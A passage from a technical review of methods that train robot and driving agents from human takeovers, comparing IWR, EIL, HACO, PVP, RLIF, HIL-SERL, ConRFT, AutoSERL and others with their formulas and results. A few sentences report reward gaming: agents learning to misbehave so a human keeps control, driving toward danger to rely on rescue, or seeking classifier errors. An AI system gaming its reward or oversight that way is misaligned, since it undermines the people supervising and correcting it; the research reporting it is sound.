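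Mandlekar and colleagues tested IWR on a simulated arm that had to pick up a rod and thread it through a ring. IWR succeeded in 87% of trials and HG-DAgger in 75%. Training on an equal amount of complete human demonstrations gave 77%. They then retrained each method on the data the others had collected. IWR still reached 87% on HG-DAgger's data, so its advantage came from how it used the data. In the same test, equal sampling raised success by 1 to 10 percentage points over uniform sampling, depending on the dataset.

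IWR's weakness is that it also clones the agent's mistakes. For the drifting car, half of each batch would come from data that include the agent's steering of +0.1 at 0 and 0.3 metres, and IWR would train the agent to copy those actions.

### Marking the last steps as bad

Spencer and colleagues' method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), sorts the recorded steps by when they happened. It learns a cost $Q_\theta(s,a)$ for each action, where lower is better, and the agent always picks the cheapest action. Three kinds of constraint shape the cost:

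- Steps that the human left alone were good enough, so $Q_\theta(s,a) \le B$, where $B$ is a fixed threshold.
- The last few steps before a takeover are an exception. They were bad, so $Q_\theta(s,a) > B$.
- While the human has control, their action must cost less than every alternative: $Q_\theta(s,a_{\text{human}}) < Q_\theta(s,a')$.

The training program adds up the violations, each in proportion to its size, and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the total. HG-DAgger corresponds to keeping only the last constraint.

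Someone has to choose how many steps count as "the last few". Spencer and colleagues used 15, because their car planned 15 steps ahead, or about three metres, and had usually been heading for trouble for that long. A poor choice makes EIL behave more like HG-DAgger.

HG-DAgger and EIL were each used to teach a real one-tenth-scale car a sharp right turn. HG-DAgger reached collision-free driving after 560 steps, while EIL needed 1,120. But HG-DAgger's final policy weaved, with a steering jerkiness of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human. Abrupt recoveries made up most of HG-DAgger's training data, so the agent learned to drive abruptly. The test covered only one turn with one supervisor, but it shows a risk of training an agent only on corrections.

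EIL's cost function resembles a critic, but its estimates at successive steps aren't linked. A mistake 20 steps before the takeover would fall outside the window, so EIL would count it as good enough.

### HACO: a critic trained on preferences

A critic can carry information back over any number of steps, provided that it has something to carry. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, supplied it from the takeovers themselves. Their method, HACO, trains a critic to minimise

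$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(y - Q(s,\hat a)\big)^2 + I\,\big(Q(s,a_{\text{agent}}) - Q(s,a_{\text{human}})\big)\right].$$

Here $\hat a$ is the action the car carried out, and $y$ is the usual TD target with the reward removed and a bonus for varied behaviour added. The second part applies only during takeovers. It shrinks when the critic raises its value for the human's action and lowers its value for the rejected one.

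HACO also trains a second critic, $Q^{\text{int}}$, to estimate the future cost of takeovers. The actor then maximises $Q - Q^{\text{int}}$, plus the bonus for variety. Each takeover has a cost only at its first step:

$$C = 1 - \frac{a_{\text{agent}}^{\top} a_{\text{human}}}{\lVert a_{\text{agent}}\rVert\,\lVert a_{\text{human}}\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions. With steering alone, it is 1 if the agent and the human steer the same way and −1 if they steer in opposite directions. In the drifting car, the agent steers +0.1 and the human steers −0.5, so the cost is 2. If the agent had already begun to steer back, at −0.1, the cost would be zero.

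Li and colleagues chose this formula because people react late. By the time the human takes over, the agent may already be correcting its error, and a fixed penalty would punish the correction. With a fixed penalty of 1 for every takeover, the trained agent stayed at its starting point and completed none of its test drives. With no takeover penalty, the agent learned to rely on the human to take over and drove straight for the road's edge. They tried each variant only once or a few times, but complete failure is hard to attribute to an unlucky run.

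### Deriving Proxy Value Propagation

Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) came from the same research group. On their project page, Peng and colleagues say they wanted to fix HACO's jittery driving, forgetting, and difficulty learning rare but essential actions.

Giving the human's action a reward of +1 and the rejected action a reward of −1 causes two problems for ordinary reinforcement learning. TD learning can't use the −1, because nobody carried out the rejected action. And when the human's action was given the +1 in a preliminary experiment, the agent learned to misbehave so that the human would keep control.

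PVP treats the two numbers as *values* instead of rewards. For each step under human control, it pulls the critic's output directly towards them:

$$J^{\text{PV}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a_{\text{agent}},a_{\text{human}})}\left[\,\lvert Q_\theta(s,a_{\text{human}}) - 1\rvert^2 + \lvert Q_\theta(s,a_{\text{agent}}) + 1\rvert^2\right].$$

This needs no next state, since it compares the critic's output with a fixed number.

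The labels cover only states in which the human had control. To reach the others, PVP adds a TD loss over all stored steps, with the reward left out:

$$J^{\text{TD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')}\left|\,Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\hat\theta}(s',a')\right|^2.$$

$Q_{\hat\theta}$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, which makes the target more stable. This loss would be useless by itself, because a critic that outputs zero everywhere satisfies it perfectly. The +1 and −1 labels rule out that solution. Training minimises $J^{\text{PV}} + J^{\text{TD}}$, so an action also gets a high value if it leads to a state where a highly valued action is available, with that value multiplied by $\gamma$ for each step in between.

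The actor trains as usual, so Peng and colleagues needed to make only small changes to two standard algorithms, TD3 for continuous actions and DQN for discrete ones.

#### The link to conservative Q-learning

Expanding the squares in the label loss gives

$$Q_\theta^2(s,a_{\text{agent}}) + Q_\theta^2(s,a_{\text{human}}) + 2 + 2\big(Q_\theta(s,a_{\text{agent}}) - Q_\theta(s,a_{\text{human}})\big).$$

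The final bracket is the same expression that HACO uses. It comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method for learning from a fixed dataset without further trials. Critics trained that way tend to overestimate the value of actions that aren't in the dataset, so CQL lowers the values of those actions and raises the values of recorded ones.

The bracket has no minimum, because a critic can always reduce it by making the human's action a little more valuable and the agent's a little less. In ordinary CQL, real rewards in the TD loss help keep the values from drifting, but here there are no rewards. The squared terms in PVP solve this because they grow faster than the bracket falls. Without the TD loss, the minimum is where the human's action has a value of +1 and the agent's has a value of −1.

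An unbounded loss is a problem when people use extreme actions, because the critic can keep raising the value of those actions and the actor soon copies them. Participants with a gamepad tended to push the stick as far as it would go. In Peng and colleagues' driving tests, HACO's success rate was zero with a gamepad, 0.139 with a keyboard and 0.355 with a steering wheel. PVP's rates were 0.920, 0.857 and 0.808, respectively.

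#### Balanced buffers

PVP draws half of each batch from the human buffer and half from the agent's, much as IWR does. The PVP paper gives the example of pulling away at the start of a drive. The human demonstrates this several times, but each demonstration lasts only a moment, and the agent's own steps soon outnumber the demonstrated ones. With uniform sampling, some agents never learned to accelerate from a standstill.

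The agent's own steps are also useful, even though they have no labels. They show how the car moves, and the TD loss needs them to propagate values to states where the human never took control.

### RLIF: learning only from the timing

PVP assumes that the human's actions are worth copying. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) questions this with the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The driver was right to step in, but an agent that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment instead of learning to avoid the situation. Something similar happened with HACO, where Li and colleagues noticed that supervisors usually slowed the car to rescue it, and that the trained agents drove slowly and gave way too often at junctions.

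RLIF, short for reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, therefore learns from the decision to intervene, using the same −1 and 0 rewards as AGSA's learning agent:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the human takes over at step } t+1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The agent then learns with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The penalty goes to the last action the agent carried out before the takeover, so the next state is known and the TD target can be computed as usual. The human's steps also go into the buffer, but only as experience of what happens after certain actions. The loss does not train the agent to imitate them.

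The method assumes that people are more likely to intervene when the agent acts badly, even if they then handle the situation badly themselves. Luo and colleagues model this with two policies. The supervisor acts according to $\pi_{\text{exp}}$ but judges the agent by the values of a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which may be much better. They intervene with a high probability $\beta$, such as 0.95, whenever

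$$Q^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s, \pi_{\text{exp}}(s)) > Q^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s, \pi_{\text{agent}}(s)) + \delta,$$

and with probability $1-\beta$ otherwise. The margin $\delta$ is the shortfall that they tolerate.

The theory compares how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one, $\pi^*$. Writing $V$ for a policy's expected return, the bounds are

$$\text{RLIF:}\quad \min\{V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}},\; V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi_{\text{exp}}}\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

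$$\text{DAgger:}\quad V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi_{\text{exp}}} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how often the learned policy disagrees with the policies it is compared against. Suppose the best possible return is 100, the supervisor's judgement corresponds to a policy worth 95, and their own driving is worth 60. With $\delta = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the final term is 5. RLIF's shortfall is then at most 10 and DAgger's at most 45.

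The comparison depends on how accurate the model of the supervisor is. The model assumes, for example, that supervisors would find no fault with their own driving, which is odd for someone whose judgement is much better than their skill. The bounds also apply to a policy that has fully optimised the takeover penalty, and training may not produce one in practice.

A more direct test is to have the expert intervene at random, so that the timing carries no information. On a simulated task where a robot hand rotates a pen, with a strong simulated expert, RLIF scored 88 out of 100 when the expert intervened according to the model and 43 when it intervened at random. On a two-legged walking task, again with a strong expert, the scores were 109 and 107, on a scale where 100 is a reference expert's performance. So good timing can matter a great deal, but not on every task.

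Luo and colleagues also tried RLIF with a person supervising a real robot arm. After six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes, the arm fitted a peg into a hole with a 1.5-millimetre tolerance in every test trial. It also learned to unfold a cloth, a task for which it would be hard to write a reward, and succeeded 95% of the time after seven rounds.

### What each method learns from the drifting car

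Take the action just before the takeover, steering +0.1 at 0.3 metres, which moved the car to 0.8 metres. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose that the critic fits PVP's labels exactly. At 0.8 metres, the human's −0.5 has a value of +1 and the agent's +0.1 a value of −1. The TD loss uses the better of the two, so PVP's target for the earlier action is

$$0 + 0.9 \times \max\{+1, -1\} = +0.9.$$

One step earlier, steering +0.1 at the lane centre gets a value of at least $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. PVP therefore assigns a positive value to the drift that led to the takeover.

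RLIF gives the same action a reward of −1. If no more takeovers follow, its target is

$$-1 + 0.9 \times 0 = -1.$$

The action at the lane centre gets a value of $0 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.9$ as long as the agent would still steer right at 0.3 metres. Once the agent finds a better action at 0.3 metres, the penalty no longer lowers the value of the action at the lane centre.

PVP's positive value takes time to appear. With continuous actions, TD3 can't check every action to find the maximum, so it uses the one the actor would choose. Early in training, the actor still proposes +0.1 at 0.8 metres, and the target is $0.9 \times (-1) = -0.9$. The target becomes positive once the actor learns the correction. PVP therefore discourages the agent from entering a state until it has learned how to correct itself there.

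| Method | Last action before the takeover: +0.1 at 0.3 m | Rejected proposal: +0.1 at 0.8 m | Human's action: −0.5 at 0.8 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Left out | Not used | Copied |
| IWR | Copied | Not used | Copied, usually with more weight |
| EIL | Marked as bad | Must cost more than the human's action | Must cost less than every alternative |
| HACO | No label, but the critics pass back both value and takeover cost | Value pushed down, takeover cost of 2 | Value pushed up |
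| PVP | Up to +0.9 | −1 | +1 |
| RLIF | −1 | Not used | Reward of 0, no imitation |

The difference between +0.9 and −1 matters little if the car can always recover from 0.8 metres and some weaving is acceptable, but it matters on ice or beside a cliff, where a correction that worked once might fail the next time. It also matters if the human's correction was poor, because PVP then passes back the value of a bad action as though the action were good.

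PVP can even assign a higher value to the drift than to driving straight. Suppose steering left at 0.3 metres would keep the car in its lane for ten steps before it reached any state with a human label. Steering left is then worth at most $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, which is less than the drift's 0.9. Two things make this less of a problem in practice. Peng and colleagues advised participants to do all the driving in the first one or two episodes, which gives +1 labels to plenty of ordinary driving in the middle of the lane. A person who dislikes the drift can also take over sooner. A takeover at 0.3 metres labels +0.1 there as −1, although it requires another intervention.

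RLIF has the opposite weakness. If a supervisor takes over on a clear road only to show the agent how to change lanes, PVP gains a useful demonstration, but RLIF penalises an action that was fine. A supervisor's slow reactions also distort the penalty. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a mistake made ten steps before the agent's last action before the takeover receives only about 35% of the penalty, while that last action receives all of it, even if the agent was already steering back. EIL's window and HACO's cosine are both attempts to deal with this delay.

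RLIF also gives no positive reward for making progress. A parked car never crashes, so it is penalized only if the supervisor takes over because it isn't moving. Luo and colleagues' model accounts for such takeovers, because standing still has a low value under any sensible reference policy. But a supervisor who sees their job only as preventing accidents would not take over for this reason.

### PVP's experiments with people

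Peng and colleagues presented PVP in 2023, and it performed best among the reward-free methods in their driving tests. In MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic and obstacles, the agents trained on 50 scenes and were tested on 50 others. In CARLA, a more detailed simulator, the agents saw a bird's-eye image and were trained and tested in the same town. Real people supervised all the training, using a keyboard in MetaDrive and a steering wheel in CARLA. The agents drove without supervision during the tests.

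| Method | MetaDrive: human steps / all steps | MetaDrive: success rate | CARLA: human steps / all steps | CARLA: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 / 51,000 | 0.045 | 6,800 / 24,000 | 0.47 |
| IWR | 35,800 / 45,000 | 0.465 | 5,700 / 24,000 | 0.60 |
| HACO | 19,200 / 40,000 | 0.139 | 4,800 / 24,000 | 0.40 |
| PVP | 14,600 / 40,000 | 0.857 | 6,600 / 24,000 | 0.73 |

PVP needed the least human control in MetaDrive, but not in CARLA. Ordinary TD3, trained on the simulator's reward without human help, reached a 70% success rate in MetaDrive after a million steps and never completed a route in CARLA. Behaviour cloning on 30,000 steps of human driving reached only 7.3% in MetaDrive, even though the human driver had succeeded 97% of the time.

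Peng and colleagues ran each reinforcement-learning baseline five times but repeated the human-supervised methods less often because people's time was limited. They give a spread whenever they repeated an experiment, and they give none for HG-DAgger, IWR or HACO, so those figures appear to come from a single run each. Every result is for the best checkpoint, the saved version of the agent that did best in testing, which makes all the methods look better.

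HACO's score is the least certain. In the HACO paper, Li and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.83 in MetaDrive, averaged over three runs of 30,000 steps with a steering wheel. When Peng and colleagues ran HACO with a wheel for 40,000 steps, it reached 0.355. The two papers share several authors and use the same simulator, so the difference probably comes from the software, the settings or the person driving. PVP scored 0.808 with a wheel, slightly below HACO's original figure. PVP's lead over the other two methods is more certain, because Li and colleagues also measured much lower scores for them, 0.64 for IWR and 0.04 for HG-DAgger.

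Peng and colleagues also removed parts of PVP to see which ones mattered. Without the TD loss, success in MetaDrive fell from 0.857 to 0.220. This is what one would expect if labels alone leave the critic's values arbitrary wherever the human never took control, because the actor still has to choose actions there. In CARLA, where the full method scored 0.73, the results were:

- 0.33 without balanced buffers
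- 0.33 without the agent's own steps
- 0.27 with the CQL loss in place of the squared labels
- 0.20 with an agent that chose its actions partly at random

The random agent was also the hardest to supervise. Participants said it swerved without warning, and they had to control 12,300 of the 24,000 steps.

These drops are large compared with the variation between full PVP runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.04 in MetaDrive and 0.08 in CARLA. But each variant was apparently run only once, with its own human data. The version without balanced buffers received only 2,800 human steps, compared with 6,600 for full PVP, so it may have done worse partly because it had fewer corrections to learn from. Mandlekar and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining on fixed datasets, and equal sampling made a much smaller difference in their experiments.

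Peng and colleagues also tried adding the simulator's reward to PVP. The success rate was 0.755 in MetaDrive and 0.467 in CARLA, both lower than without the reward. They suggest the reward may not have matched what the human supervisors wanted.

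## How are takeovers combined with a task reward?

Reward-free methods cannot check whether a correction was good. PVP treats every human action as good, and RLIF learns only from the timing of takeovers. A task reward can provide this check because it depends on whether the task was completed. On physical robots, however, the reward is usually a single signal at the end of the task, and an agent may never reach it without help.

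### Why a success signal is too slow by itself

Suppose a robot arm must push a memory card into its slot on a motherboard. It receives a reward of 1 when the card is in and 0 at every other step. If the critic starts at zero, every TD target before the first success is $0 + \gamma \times 0 = 0$. The critic's estimate stays at zero for every action, so it gives the actor no basis for choosing between them. A simulator can run millions of attempts until one succeeds by luck, but a real arm that acts ten times a second takes only 36,000 steps in an hour, and its random movements can damage the card.

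Luo and colleagues trained HIL-SERL, the system that assembled motherboards, without human help on three tasks: inserting a memory card, fitting a car dashboard panel and flipping an object in a pan. The agent's success rate was zero on all three.

A person who takes over can steer the card into the slot, which produces the reward. TD learning then starts passing the reward's value back to earlier states. After that, the agent only has to reach some point on the person's path, which is much easier than hitting the slot by chance.

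### HIL-SERL step by step

1. **Build a success test.** An operator steers the arm and labels about 200 camera images as successes and 1,000 as failures, which takes around five minutes. These images train a classifier that supplies the reward.
2. **Record demonstrations.** The operator completes the task 20 to 30 times. These recordings fill the demonstration buffer.
3. **Let the agent act.** Ten times a second, it receives camera images and readings from the arm, and chooses a movement. For tasks that involve contact, a separate controller limits how hard the arm can push.
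4. **Take over when necessary.** The operator steers with a SpaceMouse when the arm gets stuck or heads for trouble. These steps go into both the demonstration buffer and a second buffer for online data. The agent's own steps go only into the online buffer.
5. **Train at the same time.** While the robot acts, a second process draws half of each batch from each buffer, updates the critic and the actor, and regularly sends the new actor to the robot.

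The updates come from RLPD, introduced in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023). RLPD is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions chosen by another policy or by a human. Besides the equal sampling in step 5, it uses a large ensemble of critics and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Normalisation helps stop the critics from assigning huge values to actions that are rare in the training data.

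HIL-SERL's actor maximises the critic's value plus a bonus for varied behaviour, and its loss includes no reward for copying the human. A correction influences the agent only through what the critic learns about its results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the card is caught on the edge of the slot and the operator frees and inserts it in ten steps. With $\gamma = 0.97$, the first action of that correction is worth $0.97^9$, or about 0.76. If the agent later finds a way to free and insert the card in five steps, the first of those actions is worth $0.97^4$, or about 0.89, and the actor shifts towards that faster method. The slower correction was still useful because it led to the first success.

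How the operator intervenes still affects training. Luo and colleagues advise against repeated long takeovers that end in task success, especially early in training, because they lead the critic to overestimate values and can make training unstable. This is probably because the critic is trained on successes that followed from states in which only the human could have succeeded. They found that the agent improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise left it to explore.

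#### When the success test is wrong

Luo and colleagues' classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate, but each one runs many times per attempt. If just 1% of failure images were classified as successes, and the errors were independent, a failed attempt of 100 steps would have a 63% chance of earning at least one reward. Luo and colleagues therefore collect extra examples of the images that the classifier gets wrong.

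Real classifier errors are not independent, and an agent can learn to seek them out. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) warn in *ConRFT* that a robot could discover a gripper position that the classifier mistakes for success and learn to go there. Human supervision should help prevent this exploitation of a badly written reward, but only if the supervisor notices it.

For some tasks, a hand-written rule is enough to detect success. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to scoop candy from one container into another. Their program identifies candy by pixel colour, checks that the raised scoop contains some, and then checks that the amount in the scoop drops above the target container. Their rules were also more than 95% accurate, but a person judged success in the final tests.

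### What the reward and the takeovers each contributed

Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, which clones the corrections. They gave HG-DAgger the same number of training episodes and aimed for a similar number of takeovers in each. Taking over mid-movement is impractical when the robot is whipping a block out of a Jenga tower or flipping an object, so for those tasks they used ordinary behaviour cloning, with 50 and 200 demonstrations respectively. The table shows some of the tasks, with 100 test trials for each result.

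| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Success: imitation | Success: HIL-SERL | Time per attempt: imitation / HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s / 4.8 s |
| Fit solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% | 6.7 s / 3.3 s |
| Clip USB cable | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s / 4.2 s |
| Fit car dashboard panel | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s / 8.8 s |
| Fit timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s / 7.2 s |
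| Whip out Jenga block | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% | not given |
| Flip object in pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s / 3.8 s |

Across all the tasks, imitation averaged 49.7%. The timing belt was the only task that took HIL-SERL more than 2.5 hours.

The speed difference comes from the discount factor. At ten steps a second, fitting the drive takes about 33 steps with HIL-SERL and 67 with HG-DAgger. With $\gamma = 0.97$, success is worth 0.37 at the start of the faster attempt and 0.13 at the start of the slower one, so the agent gets a much higher return by finishing sooner. Imitation learning doesn't reward speed, so its policy learns to be about as slow as the person it copies.

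HIL-SERL used the classifier's labels of which attempts had worked, which HG-DAgger did not have. The comparison therefore shows the value of a reward and an algorithm that can use it, not that HIL-SERL learns better from corrections alone. Luo and colleagues also plotted the arm's positions during training on the memory card task. Under HIL-SERL, the positions gradually formed a funnel leading to the slot, because the agent learned from its own errors how to get back on course. Under HG-DAgger, they stayed more spread out.

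To measure what takeovers contributed, the HIL-SERL researchers trained agents without them, using 200 demonstrations, about ten times the usual number. These agents succeeded 48% of the time on the memory card task and never on the dashboard panel, compared with 100% on both for full HIL-SERL. On object flipping, they also reached 100%. Extra demonstrations therefore couldn't replace takeovers on the dashboard task, but a task that depends on one quick movement may not need takeovers.

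HIL-SERL learned each task from scratch, with little variation in the starting conditions, and Luo and colleagues did not test it in unstructured surroundings. Some later methods still use its recipe, however. *ReF-HIL* (2026) also starts with 20 demonstrations and continues with SpaceMouse corrections, while SiLRI and Q-OIL build on the recipe to deal with human mistakes.

### Starting from a large pretrained model

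A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. It is usually trained to imitate demonstrations from many robots and tasks. With a little extra training, a VLA can often complete a new task on some attempts, so the agent doesn't depend on a human for its first success. Takeovers then mainly correct particular failures and save time.

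#### ConRFT

Chen and colleagues began with Octo, a small vision-language-action model, and 20 to 30 demonstrations of each task. They first trained the policy and a critic on the demonstrations alone, combining behaviour cloning with a conservative form of Q-learning. Without behaviour cloning, Q-learning had a success rate of zero on every task because the demonstrations covered too few states for the critic to learn reliable values.

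Then the robot practised, and an operator took over to prevent collisions or free it when it got stuck. The corrections went into the demonstration buffer. Unlike HIL-SERL, ConRFT keeps a cloning term in the actor's loss during this stage, so the agent copies corrections as well as learning their value.

Across eight tasks, such as putting bread in a toaster and hanging a decorative knot, ConRFT raised average success from 39.4% to 96.3% after 15 to 90 minutes of practice per task. Starting from a policy with the same average success rate, HG-DAgger reached 65%. Its success rate on the knot fell from 55% to 50%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to inconsistent corrections, since the operator didn't always insert the knot at the same angle. Each task had only 20 test trials, so that drop is a single trial, but HG-DAgger still failed to improve on a task where ConRFT reached 100%.

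#### EXPO-FT

Dong and colleagues used a larger VLA, $\pi_{0.5}$, which outputs a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, instead of one action at a time. Their method, EXPO-FT, trains the VLA by imitation and adds a small network that proposes limited changes to its chunks. A critic trained on the task reward then picks the best of the original and edited chunks.

An operator can take over partway through a chunk. If the robot has planned five actions and the operator replaces the third and fourth, the training program stores a chunk with three of the robot's actions and two of the human's. The critic scores the chunk as a whole, so you can't tell from a single example whether the human's actions or the robot's were responsible for the score.

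After an average of 19.1 minutes of online robot data, EXPO-FT succeeded in all 30 test trials on each of eight tasks, including flipping a toy egg and potting a pool ball. The VLA trained only on demonstrations averaged 20.5 out of 30, and HG-DAgger averaged 22.1. On the pool shot, the score fell from 23 before any corrections to 14 with HG-DAgger.

Thirty successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate of about 90%. The 19.1 minutes also exclude the initial demonstrations, and a person had to reset the scene between many of the attempts. Dong and colleagues say the takeovers reduced the need for exploration, but their main comparisons also change the learning algorithm, so those comparisons do not show how much of the gain came from human help.

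#### Physical Intelligence's $\pi^*_{0.6}$

$\pi^*_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA that the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained on longer jobs, such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. The robot makes hundreds of attempts, a person labels each one as a success or a failure, and the company retrains the model on the whole batch before the next round.

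The reward is −1 for every step, with a large penalty for failure, so a value network can learn to predict how many steps remain until success. The program uses these predictions to score each stretch of actions. For example, if the network predicts 300 more steps and, 50 steps later, predicts 230, the robot got 70 steps closer in 50 steps, so the advantage is +20. If the advantage is above a threshold chosen for the task, the actions get the text label "Advantage: positive". Otherwise, they get a negative label. The VLA trains on all of the data with these labels as part of its input. When it later performs the task, it receives the positive label and produces the kind of actions that had that label in training.

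Human corrections get the positive label whatever the value network predicts. If a correction took 50 steps and brought success only 30 steps closer, its advantage would be −20, but the model would still learn it as an example of good behaviour. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always provide good corrections. They acknowledge that taking over disrupts the task, that even experts are inconsistent, and that corrections do little for subtle qualities such as speed. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and help with exploration, and the robot's own attempts to refine the details.

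Practice on the robot more than doubled the number of successful jobs per hour for espresso and for a varied set of laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Other tests improved results without takeovers. Two rounds of 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts increased successful folds per hour by 50%. In another test without takeovers, the model often folded a shirt with its collar facing down, but after two rounds of 600 attempts it succeeded 97% of the time.

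Each round of box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with takeovers. Output per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice its original level after the second. There was no matching run without takeovers, so we can't tell how much they helped. But the laundry results suggest that a capable model can improve a lot by practicing with a reward and no takeovers, whereas HIL-SERL's agents, which started from scratch, could not.

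### Sirius: changing the weights instead of adding a reward

Takeovers can also improve a robot that is already at work. In Sirius, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, have an operator watch the robot and rescue it when necessary, while a new policy trains on the data from earlier rounds. The policy learns by weighted behaviour cloning:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[w(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

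The weight $w$ controls how strongly the policy copies each step. Sirius sorts steps into human demonstrations, takeovers, ordinary robot steps, and robot steps just before a takeover. Takeovers get a high weight, as in IWR, and steps just before a takeover get a low one because they probably led the operator to step in.

Unlike IWR, Sirius would therefore mostly ignore the drifting car's +0.1 at 0.3 metres.

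Liu and colleagues chose not to learn values from the task reward because the operator rescues every failing attempt. Every recording therefore ends in success, and a value function has no failures to learn from. In their experiments, methods that relied on learned values did poorly on such data. Sirius raised success rates by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots over the best earlier methods, and it could discard 85% of its stored data without doing worse. But like other imitation methods, it has no signal to guide it toward a faster or more reliable way of doing the task if nobody has demonstrated one.

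### Is human attention the bottleneck?

All of these systems still require people. An operator who watches only one robot has to stay for the whole of training, and gets tired. Automatic failure detection lets one person look after several robots. *ARMADA* (2025) uses this method, and its share of time under human control fell by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius, although ARMADA needed more human control at the start. Learned schedulers such as the one in UniIntervene++ do most of the correcting themselves.

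AutoSERL removes human takeovers entirely. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, looked at when operators had to step in under HIL-SERL. The arm might hover in one place, move steadily away from its target, run into an obstacle, or get stuck against the object. They then wrote rules that use a single demonstration to deal with these situations:

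- **Straying.** A window slides along the demonstrated path as the attempt proceeds. If the arm is more than 2 centimetres from the nearest point in the window, and that point lies ahead, a motion planner moves the arm to within 5 millimetres of it.
- **Getting stuck.** If the arm makes almost no progress near the object for 20 steps, it backs off to a safe point and replays the part of the demonstration that makes contact.
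- **Letting go.** Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten automatic interventions, the program switches all of them off.

As in HIL-SERL, the corrected steps go into both buffers.

On each of six tasks, including inserting plugs, hanging a spoon and opening a drawer, AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 test trials after 8 to 45 minutes of training. With 20 demonstrations and the same training time, SERL, an earlier system without takeovers, succeeded in 20 of 50 trials on USB insertion, six on hanging a roll of correction tape, and none on the other four tasks. AutoSERL also reached 50 out of 50 at least as quickly as HIL-SERL on five of the six tasks. The agent did more than copy its demonstration of plug insertion, completing the task in 54 steps after training on a clumsy 99-step example.

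When the researchers left the automatic interventions on throughout training for the drawer task, performance peaked and then declined. They attribute this partly to the agent relying on the corrections and partly to the program misclassifying small, careful movements as a stuck arm. Removing the rule for stuck arms made the system perform worse than SERL, because the first rule could steer the arm into awkward positions and leave it there.

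These results show that simple rules can replace an operator when a task can fail in only a few predictable ways. Every task involved one held object and one target, and the main comparisons always began from the same position. The method still outperformed SERL when the starting position varied by up to 3 centimetres, but only on plug insertion. The researchers acknowledge that one demonstration is not enough to recover from highly varied failures. A human supervisor can deal with a dropped plug or a tangled cable without having planned for it.

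AutoSERL also needs more human attention than its title suggests. The system automates the steering, but someone still has to choose the recovery points on the demonstrated path, and people labelled successes by hand during training.

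## How do people actually intervene, and how good are their corrections?

Every method for learning from takeovers assumes something about the supervisor. HG-DAgger and PVP assume that the human's actions are worth copying, and RLIF assumes that a takeover usually means the agent was about to do something worse than the human would. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked these assumptions against recordings of real people before designing their own method, Q-OIL.

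Eight people who already knew how to steer a robot remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three manipulation tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. The 24 training runs totaled about 200,000 steps, and people controlled roughly 40,000 of them. They watched the arm through two simulated cameras, one on the whole workspace and one on the gripper, and took over with a SpaceMouse. The arm always started in the same position and the goal never moved, which kept the runs comparable.

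### How the researchers scored each takeover

A recording shows what a person did but not whether it helped, so Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a reference policy on each task's reward and used its value estimates to judge the person's actions. Because the reward comes only at success, a state's value is about $\gamma^n$ if the best behaviour would need $n$ more steps to succeed. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a value of 0.61 means about 50 steps to go.

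Converting values back into steps gives a score for a single action:

$$\text{Suboptimality}(s,a) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}.$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the estimated number of steps to success if the robot takes action $a$ and then behaves as well as possible. The reference policy's action is $a^*$. A perfect action scores 1. If the best action leaves 20 steps to go and the person's action leaves 30, the person's action scores 1.5.

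A similar calculation scores a whole takeover of $k$ steps:

$$\text{Progress} = \frac{n(s_t) - n(s_{t+k})}{k}.$$

A 20-step takeover that starts 60 steps from success and ends 50 steps away scores 0.5. The reference policy would score about 1, and a takeover that leaves the robot further from success scores below zero.

### People step in when progress stalls

People typically took over after the estimated value had levelled off or fallen over the preceding steps. They did not seem to be reacting to single bad actions, because the robot's action when they took over was about as good, compared with the reference policy's choice, as at any other moment. This pattern held for every participant and every task.

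When a robot arm hovers above a can, for example, no single small movement is much of a mistake, but after a second or two the operator concludes that the arm is stuck.

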